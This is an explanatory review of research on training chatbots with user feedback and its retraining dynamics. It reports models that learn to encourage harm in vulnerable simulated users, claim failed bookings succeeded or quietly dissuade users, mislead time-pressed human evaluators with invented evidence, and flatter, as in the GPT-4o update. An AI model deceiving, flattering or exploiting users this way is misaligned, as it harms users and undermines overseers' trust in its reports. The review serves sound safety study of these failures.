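The experiments are limited because simulated users, not real people, rated the replies. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of these users reward harm, so the results cannot show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails and the harmful actions that always turn out well. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and that the 2% result means only a few real users would need to give feedback of this kind for this to happen. They add that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

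This reply deals well with the objection that most people are not gameable, but it is less convincing about noise. The simulated users rated every reply, and the gameable ones rewarded harm fairly consistently. Real users rarely give feedback, as the scarcity of Love reactions in Meta's chatbot shows. A pattern among 2% of users may be hard to learn from so little feedback, and the simulations don't show how much data it would take. The simulated conversations were also only one or two turns long. When the team tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase noticeably.

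Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This pattern in real products is consistent with the simulations, but it is weak evidence because there are few cases and few companies disclose what they optimise for.

Ratings levelled off, which shows that training had stabilised, but only with simulated users who never learn from experience, complain to others or leave. The team did not train the harmful behaviour out of the finished model to see whether it would return, but the runs with added safety data come close to such a test. In those runs, harmful therapy talk persisted even though the safety data consistently trained against it, which suggests that the pattern is robust as long as the same users keep rating the replies.

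### When safety training protects a model

A follow-up by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (April 2026), *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, shows that the outcome depends on the model that training starts from. They trained 11 public chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and adapted the therapy, advice and politics environments so that half the users in each were gameable. In the therapy environment, notes still described those users as easily persuaded. In the other two, the model had to infer which users were gameable from their writing style. Gameable users sought validation when asking for advice, or sounded entrenched in their political views.

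The team used GRPO, a training method that generates several replies to the same prompt and makes the better-rated ones more likely. Each run covered 600 prompts with five replies per prompt, and the team repeated every run three times. A separate language model scored how harmful the replies were. The main measure was the largest gap in harmfulness during training between replies to gameable users and replies to other users.

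The table gives the rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between this gap and each of three properties of the models. A negative number means that models with more of the property became less harmful towards gameable users.

| Environment | Model size | General capability | Safer score on a sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 | −0.63 | +0.31 |
| Advice on actions | +0.81 | +0.90 | −0.87 |
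| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 | −0.57 |

Larger models were much less harmful in therapy talk and more harmful in the other two environments. The difference between therapy and advice is puzzling, because in both a user is tempted to do something harmful and asks a chatbot about it. To explain it, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice environment one step at a time. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Adding notes about the user's vulnerability made little reliable difference. When they also removed the difference in writing style between the two groups, the correlations came close to those in therapy talk.

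Their explanation is that larger models respond more cautiously to an explicit warning, such as a therapist's role or a note that the user is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing that someone wants validation and at supplying it.

Size alone does not protect a model. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. Safety training helps because it makes harmful replies rare, and training on ratings can only reward replies that appear in the samples. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, KTO may reinforce rare harmful replies more easily because it picks the best-rated conversations from a large pool, and these can include a single unusual reply.

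A developer could not have predicted this protection from the models' first answers. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all started training on therapy talk with no gap between the two groups of users. The smallest stayed safe for the first half of training, then became more harmful than much smaller models. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either, though a sycophancy test did for advice on actions, where the harmful strategy was to tell people what they wanted to hear.

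The simulated users also gave high ratings to better behaviour. In the two advice-giving environments, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn higher ratings, and several larger models reached high ratings in therapy talk without much harmful encouragement. The same approval signal can therefore lead to quite different behaviour, depending on what the starting model tends to say.

These correlations come from 11 models in a few families, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The harmfulness scores, which a model assigned, matched human ratings almost as closely as the human ratings matched each other, although the human raters were the three researchers themselves. The ratings from the model that simulated users are less reliable, because they agreed poorly with those of a second language model. The chatbots might have learned different behavior if another model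 had simulated the users.

### Approval for failures that people cannot see

An outside reader can see at once that the advice in therapy conversations is bad, but a user who asks for help with a booking lacks the information needed to judge the reply. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted that a booking had failed, so it learned to announce a successful booking. Users who couldn't see the error message were pleased. Any user, gullible or not, would make the same mistake if they rated the reply before arriving at the restaurant.

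GPT-4o-mini received the error message and instructions explaining that hiding errors counted as deception. With the filter in place, the chatbot stopped inventing bookings, but as a side effect it began to talk people out of making them. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The chatbot agreed that subtitles were tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer. It never mentioned the tool's failure. Williams and colleagues consider this harder to detect than the original lie, which the user would eventually discover.

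An earlier study found a similar problem with real people as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to decide whether a model's answers were correct. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to check the answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to check a short program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after approval training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

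For the reading task, the team trained one model on a reward built from judgements of similar answers and another on a general reward built from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

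After training, people approved of the answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table gives approval in percentage points and the other figures as shares before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
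| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two possible answers were wrong more than half the time. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. In programming, it wrote less readable code with fewer of the common errors that people look for, so faulty programs passed the evaluators' tests.

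The behaviour was hard to detect because nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in their own study.

The programming result calls for some caution because the team built the evaluators' shortcut directly into the reward. It shows what happens when a reward accurately copies a human weakness, and the two reading experiments show that rewards learned from people's judgements can have the same effect. People might also have caught more errors without the time limits. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the exact rates are out of date, but the problem persists wherever a model's work is harder to check than to approve.

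Eshuijs and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to exploit flaws in a company's real training environments and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Several countermeasures worked, including more varied safety training. These models exploited automated checks, whereas the evaluators in the 2024 study were people doing their best under time pressure.

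Wen and colleagues trained each model against a fixed reward and did not collect new judgements for another round. A new reward model trained on what the misled evaluators approved would have learned to favour the same convincing mistakes. The study therefore shows how a self-reinforcing pattern could begin, but not whether it would last.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update brought some of these problems into a product with hundreds of millions of users. In an account published on 29 April 2025, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second account, published on 2 May, it explained that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks added to the reward can favour more agreeable answers.

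OpenAI reported that in some cases stored information about a user had increased the effects of sycophancy, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general. This is very different from the deliberate targeting of vulnerable users in the simulations, but stored notes are the kind of information that made that targeting possible.

The update passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy. A standard sycophancy test would probably have caught a change this broad, but it might have missed a model that flattered only a small group, as the 2% experiment shows.

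To limit the damage, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It then restored an earlier version of GPT-4o. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, offer some users an optional early test phase and give more weight to testers' impressions. The most important change here is that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good, which gives someone the authority to overrule users' approval.

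People noticed this pattern and OpenAI quickly reversed it, although there had been no sign of a problem in the approval figures. Less obvious flattery could have lasted much longer.

### User signals in a commercial chatbot

Meta had already been working for some time on an approach in which the main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies, rather than directly from users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the characters. In week-long A/B tests after the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions raised both measures.

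The team also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These predictions broadly agreed with the annotators' preferences when the team compared successive versions. As direct rewards for reinforcement learning, however, they had four biases:

- Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer. The prediction model therefore favoured long answers over questions that might have led to a better one.
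- Thumbs-up clicks often came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learned to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model could predict ratings by recognising the activity, without judging the quality of the reply.
- A user who was already happy or annoyed carried that mood into the next rating, and the model gave too much weight to the earlier turns.

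The first two threaten a model's behaviour more directly, because they raise the score of one reply over another in the same conversation. The other two depend mainly on what came before the reply. If they add the same amount to every possible reply's score, they don't change which one training favours, but they make real differences in quality harder to learn. They become dangerous if a reply can steer the conversation towards an activity or mood that earns more clicks.

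The team optimised version 12 too hard, and it scored better on one reward model without becoming more engaging. This is over-optimisation of the kind that Gao and colleagues measured, but in a commercial product. One reward model, trained on conversations with the public, rated the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, the share of people using the characters rose by only 0.05%, and the amount of use among active people fell by 2.9%.

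The failure alone does not show that user signals are worse than annotator feedback, since the reward model behind it was trained on preferences. The team still cites it, along with the four biases, as a reason to use predicted user reactions only to help select example replies for later training. It also aims for new versions to win about 60% of comparisons according to the reward models, and treats anything above 65% as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

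Some habits were harder to trace to the reward. Emoji use had jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it by changing the annotation guidelines and training data. In a separate experiment, they removed all emojis from the text shown to the reward model so that it could not reward their use. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A habit can therefore pass from one version to the next through the training conversations, even without being rewarded.

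Version 12 and the April update to GPT-4o were both failures that people noticed and corrected, but the warning signs were different. Meta's team saw a fall in engagement, the metric they were trying to increase. Checking engagement would not have exposed the problem with the GPT-4o update, because users liked it and came back more often.

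## Where repeated retraining on user reactions comes to rest

OpenAI and Meta's team both intervened after a bad update. If nobody intervenes, users' reactions to one model become training data for the next, and users then react to that model's answers. The main theorems on where this retraining loop settles come from work on performative prediction. They show that the loop can settle on a model that looks best on all the data the developer has, even though another model would do better.

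### The best model on its own data

Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction in 2020 and distinguished two ways in which a model can be best. Let R(a, b) be the average error of model b on the data that appear when the company deploys model a. Then a model θ is

performatively stable if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every other model θ′

performatively optimal if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ′, θ′) for every other model θ′

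A stable model is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, while an optimal model is the best when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. A developer can check for stability by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. Current data cannot rule out a better model, however, because the data that would favour that model only appear once someone deploys it. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) therefore compares stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

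Retraining is certain to reach a stable model if users' reactions change only a little when the model changes. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, restate the condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved, which amounts to

ε × L / γ < 1

Here ε is the most the data can move when the model moves by one unit, L is how strongly the slope of the error function responds to a change in the data, and γ is how sharply the error curves around its lowest point. If the model moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most ε × L, and the best-fitting model moves by at most ε × L / γ. When ε × L / γ is below 1, each round of retraining moves the model less than the round before. The theorem assumes that the error forms a single smooth bowl, which is not true of large neural networks.

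*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can converge to the worst model available. Its example is abstract, but it can describe an assistant that teaches users to do a task instead of doing it for them. Suppose θ is the effort the assistant puts into teaching and z is how much users want to be taught. People who get more teaching come to want more, so z = 0.75 × θ. The developer's score is θ × z − θ²/2, where the second term is a penalty for effort.

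Suppose the assistant starts with an effort of θ = 2. Users' interest is then 1.5 and the score is 1. For users with an interest of 1.5, the best level of effort is 1.5, which would raise the score to 1.125, so retraining cuts the effort to 1.5. Interest then falls to 1.125 and the score drops to 0.56. The next round cuts the effort again, and each cut looks like an improvement on the data the developer has at the time. This continues until the assistant no longer teaches and nobody wants it to. The score there is zero, the lowest of any level of effort.

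In this example, retraining converges to the worst point whenever the influence on users is between 0.5 and 1. The loss also has no upper limit. If the assistant's effort could go up to 20, the best score would be 100 instead of 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the model has little influence, but Miller and colleagues point out that the proven limit on the distance between them is often too large to be useful.

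"Optimal" here refers to the developer's own score. If the score measures approval, the optimal model is the one that pleases users most, taking into account its influence on them, and a model could achieve that by making users easier to please. Falling short of the optimum therefore doesn't necessarily make a stable model a degraded stable equilibrium, and reaching the optimum doesn't rule that out.

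### How approval can build on itself

Hardt analyses a loop simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a model forecasts approval f for one type of answer, and users then give such answers an average approval of s + c × f. Here s is the part of approval that does not depend on the model, and c is the feedback coefficient. For an assistant, c would be positive if the assistant gave more of the answers it expected to please users, and users rated those answers more highly as they got used to them.

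Retraining to minimise squared error replaces the old forecast with the average approval that users actually gave:

next forecast = s + c × current forecast

The forecast stops changing when it equals s / (1 − c). If it starts at zero, the first round brings it to s, the second adds c × s, and the third adds c² × s. The total approaches s / (1 − c) as long as c lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose there are two types of answer, with invented values for s and c. Users like candid answers better at first (s = 1.0), but users' approval of them depends little on the forecast (c = 0.2). Flattering answers start lower (s = 0.6), but approval of them depends more on the forecast (c = 0.7), so it reinforces itself more strongly. If both forecasts start at zero, they develop as follows.

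| Round of retraining | Candid answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.94 |
| Fixed point | 1.25 | 2.00 |

A developer who stopped retraining after two rounds would conclude that users prefer candour, but from the third round on, the model ranks flattery first. Restoring an earlier version only delays this, because the model's forecast of user reactions to each type of answer has a single fixed point and moves towards it from any starting value.

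Hardt shows that the same recursion holds exactly for yes-or-no reactions, such as thumbs-up clicks, if s and f are log-odds, the scale on which zero means a 50% chance. On that scale, users in the example would initially approve of 73% of candid answers and 65% of flattering ones. At the fixed point, they would approve of 78% and 88%. The developer would see only improvement, since approval rises for both types.

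If c is 1 or more and s is positive, forecasts that start at zero never settle. With c = 1.5 and s = 0.6, they go from 0 to 0.6 to 1.5 to 2.85 and keep growing. On the log-odds scale, this means the chance of a thumbs-up climbs towards 100%.

At the fixed point, users give each type of answer exactly the approval that the model forecasts, so the developer would find no prediction error that could reveal a problem. Kabra and Patel prove for a similar case that retraining also reaches the performatively optimal model, as long as the model's influence shifts only the average outcome and is not too strong. No other model would then solve the prediction problem better. If flattery leaves users worse off, the problem is that approval is used to choose answers, however well the model forecasts it.

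A gap between stable and optimal models opens up when the model also affects how widely outcomes vary. Let σ be how much the spread of users' ratings grows with the forecast. For a single type of answer, Kabra and Patel show that

error of the stable model = error of the optimal model × (1 + σ² / (1 − c)²)

With σ = 0.3, the stable model's error is 14% higher for candid answers and twice as high for flattering ones. Retraining treats the current spread as fixed, so it does not lower the forecast to reduce the spread.

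Real retraining also uses a limited number of ratings, so forecasts keep moving around the fixed point without settling on it. By Kabra and Patel's formula, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and each round uses 100 of them, forecasts typically end up about 0.10 from the fixed point for candid answers and 0.14 for flattering ones. Larger samples shrink these movements, as does a penalty on changing the model that grows stronger over time.

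### What a penalty on large forecasts can undo

Hardt's remedy for strong feedback is regularisation. The developer adds δ × f² to the error that training minimises, which divides each new forecast by 1 + δ:

next forecast = (s + c × current forecast) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point becomes s / (1 + δ − c), and retraining converges whenever c lies between zero and 1 + δ. For example, it converges at c = 1.5 if δ is above 0.5.

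The penalty also changes which type of answer scores higher. At δ = 0.45, candid and flattering answers both settle at 0.80. At δ = 1, candid answers settle at 0.56 and flattering ones at 0.46. The penalty lowers the score of flattering answers more because more of that score comes from feedback. As δ increases, the ratio between the two scores approaches the ratio between their values of s.

A developer who judged the model by its accuracy would find it hard to choose a δ above 0.45. With δ = 1, each forecast is half the approval users actually give. The unpenalised model would therefore score better in tests on fresh data, because it forecasts approval correctly, but it ranks flattery first. Kabra and Patel prove that a suitable penalty can move the fixed point to the performatively optimal model when the spread varies, but the size of that penalty depends on how outcomes respond to the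 model. Hardt shows how to estimate c from successive rounds of retraining.

Even a strong penalty only recovers the ranking by s, which is also a form of approval. If users prefer flattery from the start, the penalty preserves that preference. The affirming chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested got higher ratings after a single conversation, before any retraining, which suggests that flattery may have the higher s in some settings. Hardt's video example avoids this problem because its stable part is quality. For an assistant, someone would have to show that users' approval before the loop begins tracks how much the assistant helps them.

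Hardt draws a reassuring conclusion, based mainly on the case where c is the same for everything the model ranks. All scores then grow by the same factor, 1 / (1 − c), so their order follows s. If c were 0.7 for both types of answer in the example, candid answers would settle at 3.33 and flattering ones at 2.0. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, but repeated retraining still eventually ranks items by quality.

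This works for feedback of any strength if the developer rescales the forecasts to a fixed overall size after every round, so that only their relative sizes matter. In the 90% example, Hardt's bound on the remaining distortion shrinks by 10% per round, so it takes 22 rounds to fall by 90%. A company that retrained monthly would need nearly two years, and users would see the distorted ranking in the meantime.

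Hardt also allows feedback to vary, but his theorem for rescaled forecasts then requires that feedback not change the ranking by s. The candid and flattering answers violate this condition, but his formula for the unscaled case covers them and gives the reversal in the table. Whether retraining preserves users' initial ranking thus depends on whether c differs between types of answer. Showing an item more prominently may well raise clicks on good and bad items by a similar amount. Flattery could plausibly produce stronger feedback, since users may come to expect it, but Hardt's theorems don't show whether it does.

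### When a model trains on its own answers

A retraining loop can also form through the text itself, if developers train a new model on conversations in which an older model wrote half of every exchange. Hardt analyzes the simplest version, in which the new model copies the patterns in its training data exactly. If a share λ of the data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed outside source, each round multiplies the distance between the model and that source by λ. When λ is nine tenths, the distance falls by a tenth per round, and the model still ends up matching the source.

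Developers often keep old data and add new data to it, which slows this down greatly. If each round adds nine parts of the model's own text and one part of outside text to a growing pool, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

With no outside data, retraining leaves the model unchanged, so every model is a fixed point. None is stable, however, because a disturbance neither grows nor fades. A habit that the model picks up by accident would remain at the same level, unlike the emoji use of Meta's characters, which grew during training.

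### Getting stuck for lack of trying

In Hardt's model, each type of answer reaches the same end point regardless of its starting point. In other retraining loops, the outcome depends on early chance, because users can react only to the answers they get.

Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, study a simplified retraining loop. Users adapt their behaviour strategically, and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. The developer retrains greedily, always following what the current data favour and never trying an alternative just to learn about it. The AI and the users share the same objective, so no one gains from flattery or deception. An equilibrium in this setting is a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every instance of the model, the system has a nonzero probability of settling on an outcome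 worse than the best equilibrium.

Research on multi-armed bandits explains why greedy learning gets stuck. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the basic case, in which the best option returns 0 on its first trial, another returns 1, and a greedy learner stays with the worse option forever.

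Suppose an assistant can answer a vague request immediately, which pleases 60% of users, or ask a clarifying question first, which pleases 80%. The developer tries each approach once, and from then on the assistant uses whichever has the higher average approval. There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the clarifying question fails and the immediate answer succeeds. The question then has an average of zero, while the immediate answer's average can fall but never reach zero, because it has already succeeded once. The assistant therefore never asks a clarifying question again, so it never collects the data that could correct the mistake.

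More initial trials make this less likely but do not always rule it out. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) determines exactly when greedy learning succeeds or fails. In the failing cases, the learner has a positive probability of getting stuck permanently on a "decoy", a worse option that looks like the best one however often the learner tries it. Trying one option can prevent this if it also provides information about others. The best-known successes of greedy learning are on problems where the learner sees a description of each situation and payoffs depend linearly on that description.

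Trying alternatives means that some users get an answer the developer expects to be worse, mainly for the benefit of later users. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) argues that over a limited period it can be better to accept a small risk of getting stuck on a worse option. The learner stays greedy, but a form of regularisation makes it require more evidence before abandoning an option. This argument is reasonable for a model that a company will soon replace, but weaker if the successor trains on the old model's data, because an early mistake then persists after the old model is replaced.

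Language models are also less rigid than the learner in these examples. They choose answers at random according to probabilities, so a style that has become less common still appears occasionally and can collect new ratings. A penalty for moving away from the original model helps by keeping the probability of every answer above zero. Permanent lock-in is therefore less likely than in the simplest bandit model, but a style that appears once in a million answers might take a very long time to collect enough ratings to recover. The result of Banihashem and colleagues does not show that lock-in is common, because a "positive probability" can be very small.

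They also find a group of cases, too large to dismiss as isolated exceptions, in which the system converges to an outcome strictly worse than its starting state, which they call model deterioration. A hypothetical example shows how this could happen without any conflict of interest. Most users of a coding assistant want a quick fix, and those who want an explanation add "step by step" to their prompts. At first the assistant responds correctly to both groups. Then a batch of explanations happens to concern unusually hard problems and gets poor ratings, so greedy retraining replaces explanations with quick fixes. Users stop typing "step by step" because it no longer has any effect, and the developer loses the data that could have shown that explanations were the right response.

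### Small models that retrain every night

Most research on learning from feedback measures only one or a few rounds of improvement. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, instead simulated 127 "lives" of small AI agents, most between 14 days and a year long. Each day, an agent with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to most of them. A judge then chose which attempts the agent should learn from, and overnight training made the agent more likely to repeat those attempts. The paper is a November 2026 preprint funded by the company Decentralized Science, one of Kongsilp's two affiliations.

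Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. Untrained agents scored about 13 out of 100 on an exam made up of separate tasks. The table shows average exam scores after two weeks, usually over five lives. Some simulated users reacted plainly to the result, while others were sometimes polite or vague.

| Who chose the lessons | Simulated users | Exam score on day 14 |
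|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Plain | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | Plain | 42 |
| The agent itself | Plain | 27 |
| The agent itself, after hearing the user | Plain | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14 |
| A separate model that read users' reactions, version 1 | Plain | 40 |
| The same, version 2 | Polite or vague | 23 |
| The same, version 3 | Polite or vague | 45 |

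Agents that judged their own work learned quickly at first, averaging 55 after a week, and then lost most of the gain. In a longer experiment, five agents that judged themselves after hearing the user fell from an average of about 52 on day 6 to 5 at the end of a year, when three of them scored zero. An agent that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after the first two weeks. Kongsilp also tried four ways of storing what the agent had learned, including some meant to protect old lessons, and none stopped the decline.

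Version 2 of the separate reader failed because it scored politeness as approval. One user asked for a pair of loafers, and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five agents that used this reader learned from one to three such failures on the first night. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57. These users were not pleased with the result, so a more accurate reader could in principle fix the problem.

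Version 3 first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. This test was not independent, because Kongsilp had added examples of users giving thanks for failed efforts to version 3's training after seeing version 2 fail. Four of version 3's five agents scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth learned from a single polite give-up on the first night, and its score fell to zero and stayed there for the full 60 days.

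That fifth life comes closest to a degraded stable equilibrium in the shop. A collapsed agent hardly ever buys anything, so nearly all its attempts fail, and any failure that the reader wrongly accepts trains it to keep failing in the same way. Each night's training also repeats recent lessons, which keeps the bad ones in use when few new ones arrive. The other four agents reached a much better state with the same set-up, at least for a while. The collapse persisted, but Kongsilp did not test whether it was stable, for example by giving the agent some correct lessons to see if it recovered.

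The other four agents faded instead of collapsing. Their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of all their lessons were failures. They had been learning from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for agents that used the true outcome. Too few lessons may have caused the fading, but in an earlier experiment agents with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing this explanation by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. The four agents' scores were still falling when the experiment ended, so they had not yet reached a resting point.

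Across 97 lives, agents with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons in the first two weeks tended to score lower on the day-14 exam (rank correlation −0.81). Excluding the agents that learned from true outcomes weakened the correlation to −0.61. Kongsilp calls the result partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. Among agents that judged themselves, the share of failures barely differed between good and bad results.

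The first night is better evidence, since all agents began at about the same level. Of the 20 agents that used one of the separate readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the remaining one never learned anything. As in the bandit examples, a little early bad luck had lasting effects.

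The shop is a narrow test because the agents learned little there beyond completing a purchase. They bought something in 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. Agents learning a more complex skill, or larger agents that judge their work better, might not gain or lose the skill so abruptly.

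The last experiment is closer to training on sincere approval. Kongsilp moved the agents to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which a commercial language model plays the customer. The customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so it can't check whether the agent did what it promised. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect. Version 3 of the reader interpreted such reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

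The larger agents that learned from customers' reactions went from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4% in 30 days. Approval does not explain the whole drop, because agents of the same size that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their correct lessons came from airline tasks, and they got worse at the other tasks. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% is not statistically significant. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, where agents trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions ended at 2%. The smaller agents learned about two lessons a day from customers' reactions and kept their airline score.

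In one life, the share of practice tasks the agent completed fell from 17% in the first five days to under 1% by days 21 to 25, while its conversations grew from about 15 turns to 22. Every simulated customer started with no memory of the agent's earlier failures, but real customers would eventually discover that their flights were still booked, and some would stop thanking the agent or stop using it.

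## How users' preferences and beliefs shift with the system

Unlike Kongsilp's simulated customers, real users get used to an assistant's manner and come to believe some of its answers. So the people rating the answers change along with the model trained on their ratings, and a pattern can become stable in both.

Wei and colleagues, in whose theory each model trains on the answers that users picked from its predecessor's candidates, describe this process with two update rules. With very many candidates, the first rule is

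new share of a style = old share × exp(τ × appeal) / Z

The appeal of a style measures how well its features match users' current preferences. τ measures how consistently users pick the more appealing candidate, and Z makes the shares add up to one. The same exponential weighting describes training on a reward model, except that here the reward changes. Under the second rule, users' preferences shift part of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

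Suppose a model writes in two unrelated styles, A and B, so each style's appeal equals users' preference for it. Let τ be 1, and let preferences move halfway towards the model's output each round. The table shows how the system changes from two starting points. In the even start, the model uses both styles equally often and users prefer A by 0.6 to 0.4. In the other, the model writes 70% of its answers in style A, but users prefer B by 0.6 to 0.4.

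| Round | Even start: share of A | Even start: preference for A | A has a head start: share of A | A has a head start: preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.57 | 66% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.58 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.60 | 71% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 73% | 0.68 | 84% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.95 | almost 100% | 0.98 |

From the even start, the preference for A first falls, because the model still shows users both styles about equally often, and then rises as A takes over. If users begin with a preference of 0.6 for B, the numbers are mirrored and B takes over. When shares and preferences are both exactly even, nothing changes, but a small imbalance soon grows by about 39% per round. The even split is therefore an unstable equilibrium, separating starting points that lead to A from those that lead to B.

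If users had kept their original preferences, style B would have overtaken style A in round 5, despite A's head start. But users see so much of A in the first round that they come to prefer it, so A wins even though they originally liked it less. The model has no separate measure of benefit, so whether users have lost anything depends on which of their changing preferences should count.

The lock-in theorem covers the last stretch of such a run. It applies to any type of output whose features differ from those of every other type. If the model already produces that type almost all the time, and users' preferences are already close to its features, the share of all other types shrinks toward zero by at least a fixed factor each round. In the two-style example, the conditions require a share above 87.5% and a preference above about 0.82. The run with an even start meets both conditions in round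 8, and from then on the theorem guarantees that B's share falls by at least a third per round. The theorem doesn't cover the earlier rounds, which have to be worked out one at a time.

Wei and colleagues also show that lock-in does not occur between outputs with identical features. Users cannot favour one over the other, so their choices do not change the ratio between the two. If a true and a false answer look the same to users, their choices can therefore favour answers with that appearance, but cannot make the true answer more common relative to the false one.

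In the team's experiments, an image generator trained only on simulated users' picks went from producing about 10% aeroplanes to over 95% in 20 rounds when the users started out preferring aeroplanes. When they started out preferring cats, it moved towards cats. But this is a weak test of changing preferences. The simulated users adapted by only 1% per round, so in 20 rounds their preferences could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's output. Most of the change in the generator's output must have come from users repeatedly picking what they had liked from the start.

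The theory also assumes that people come to like what they see often. Some may get bored with it instead, which would work against lock-in. And the theory assumes that all users share the same preferences, whereas a real product has groups of users who want different things.

### What fixed reference data can do

A developer can keep the loop from running away by adding the same outside data in every round. If η is the share of training data that comes from users' picks, then

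next model = (1 − η) × reference data + η × users' picks

The reference data pull every model towards the same place, wherever it starts. If the pull is strong enough, each round of retraining brings any two states of the system closer together. Two different equilibria would stay the same distance apart, so there can be only one, and the system converges to it from every starting point.

Wei and colleagues prove that this happens if

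η × (2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) + 4τ × e^(4τ)) < 1

The first term in the outer brackets limits how much a change in the model can alter the next round's picks, and the second limits the effect of a change in users' preferences. At τ = 1, the terms are 139 and 218, so η must be below 1/357, or about 0.28%. More than 99.7% of the training data would have to be reference data, leaving almost no training on users' picks.

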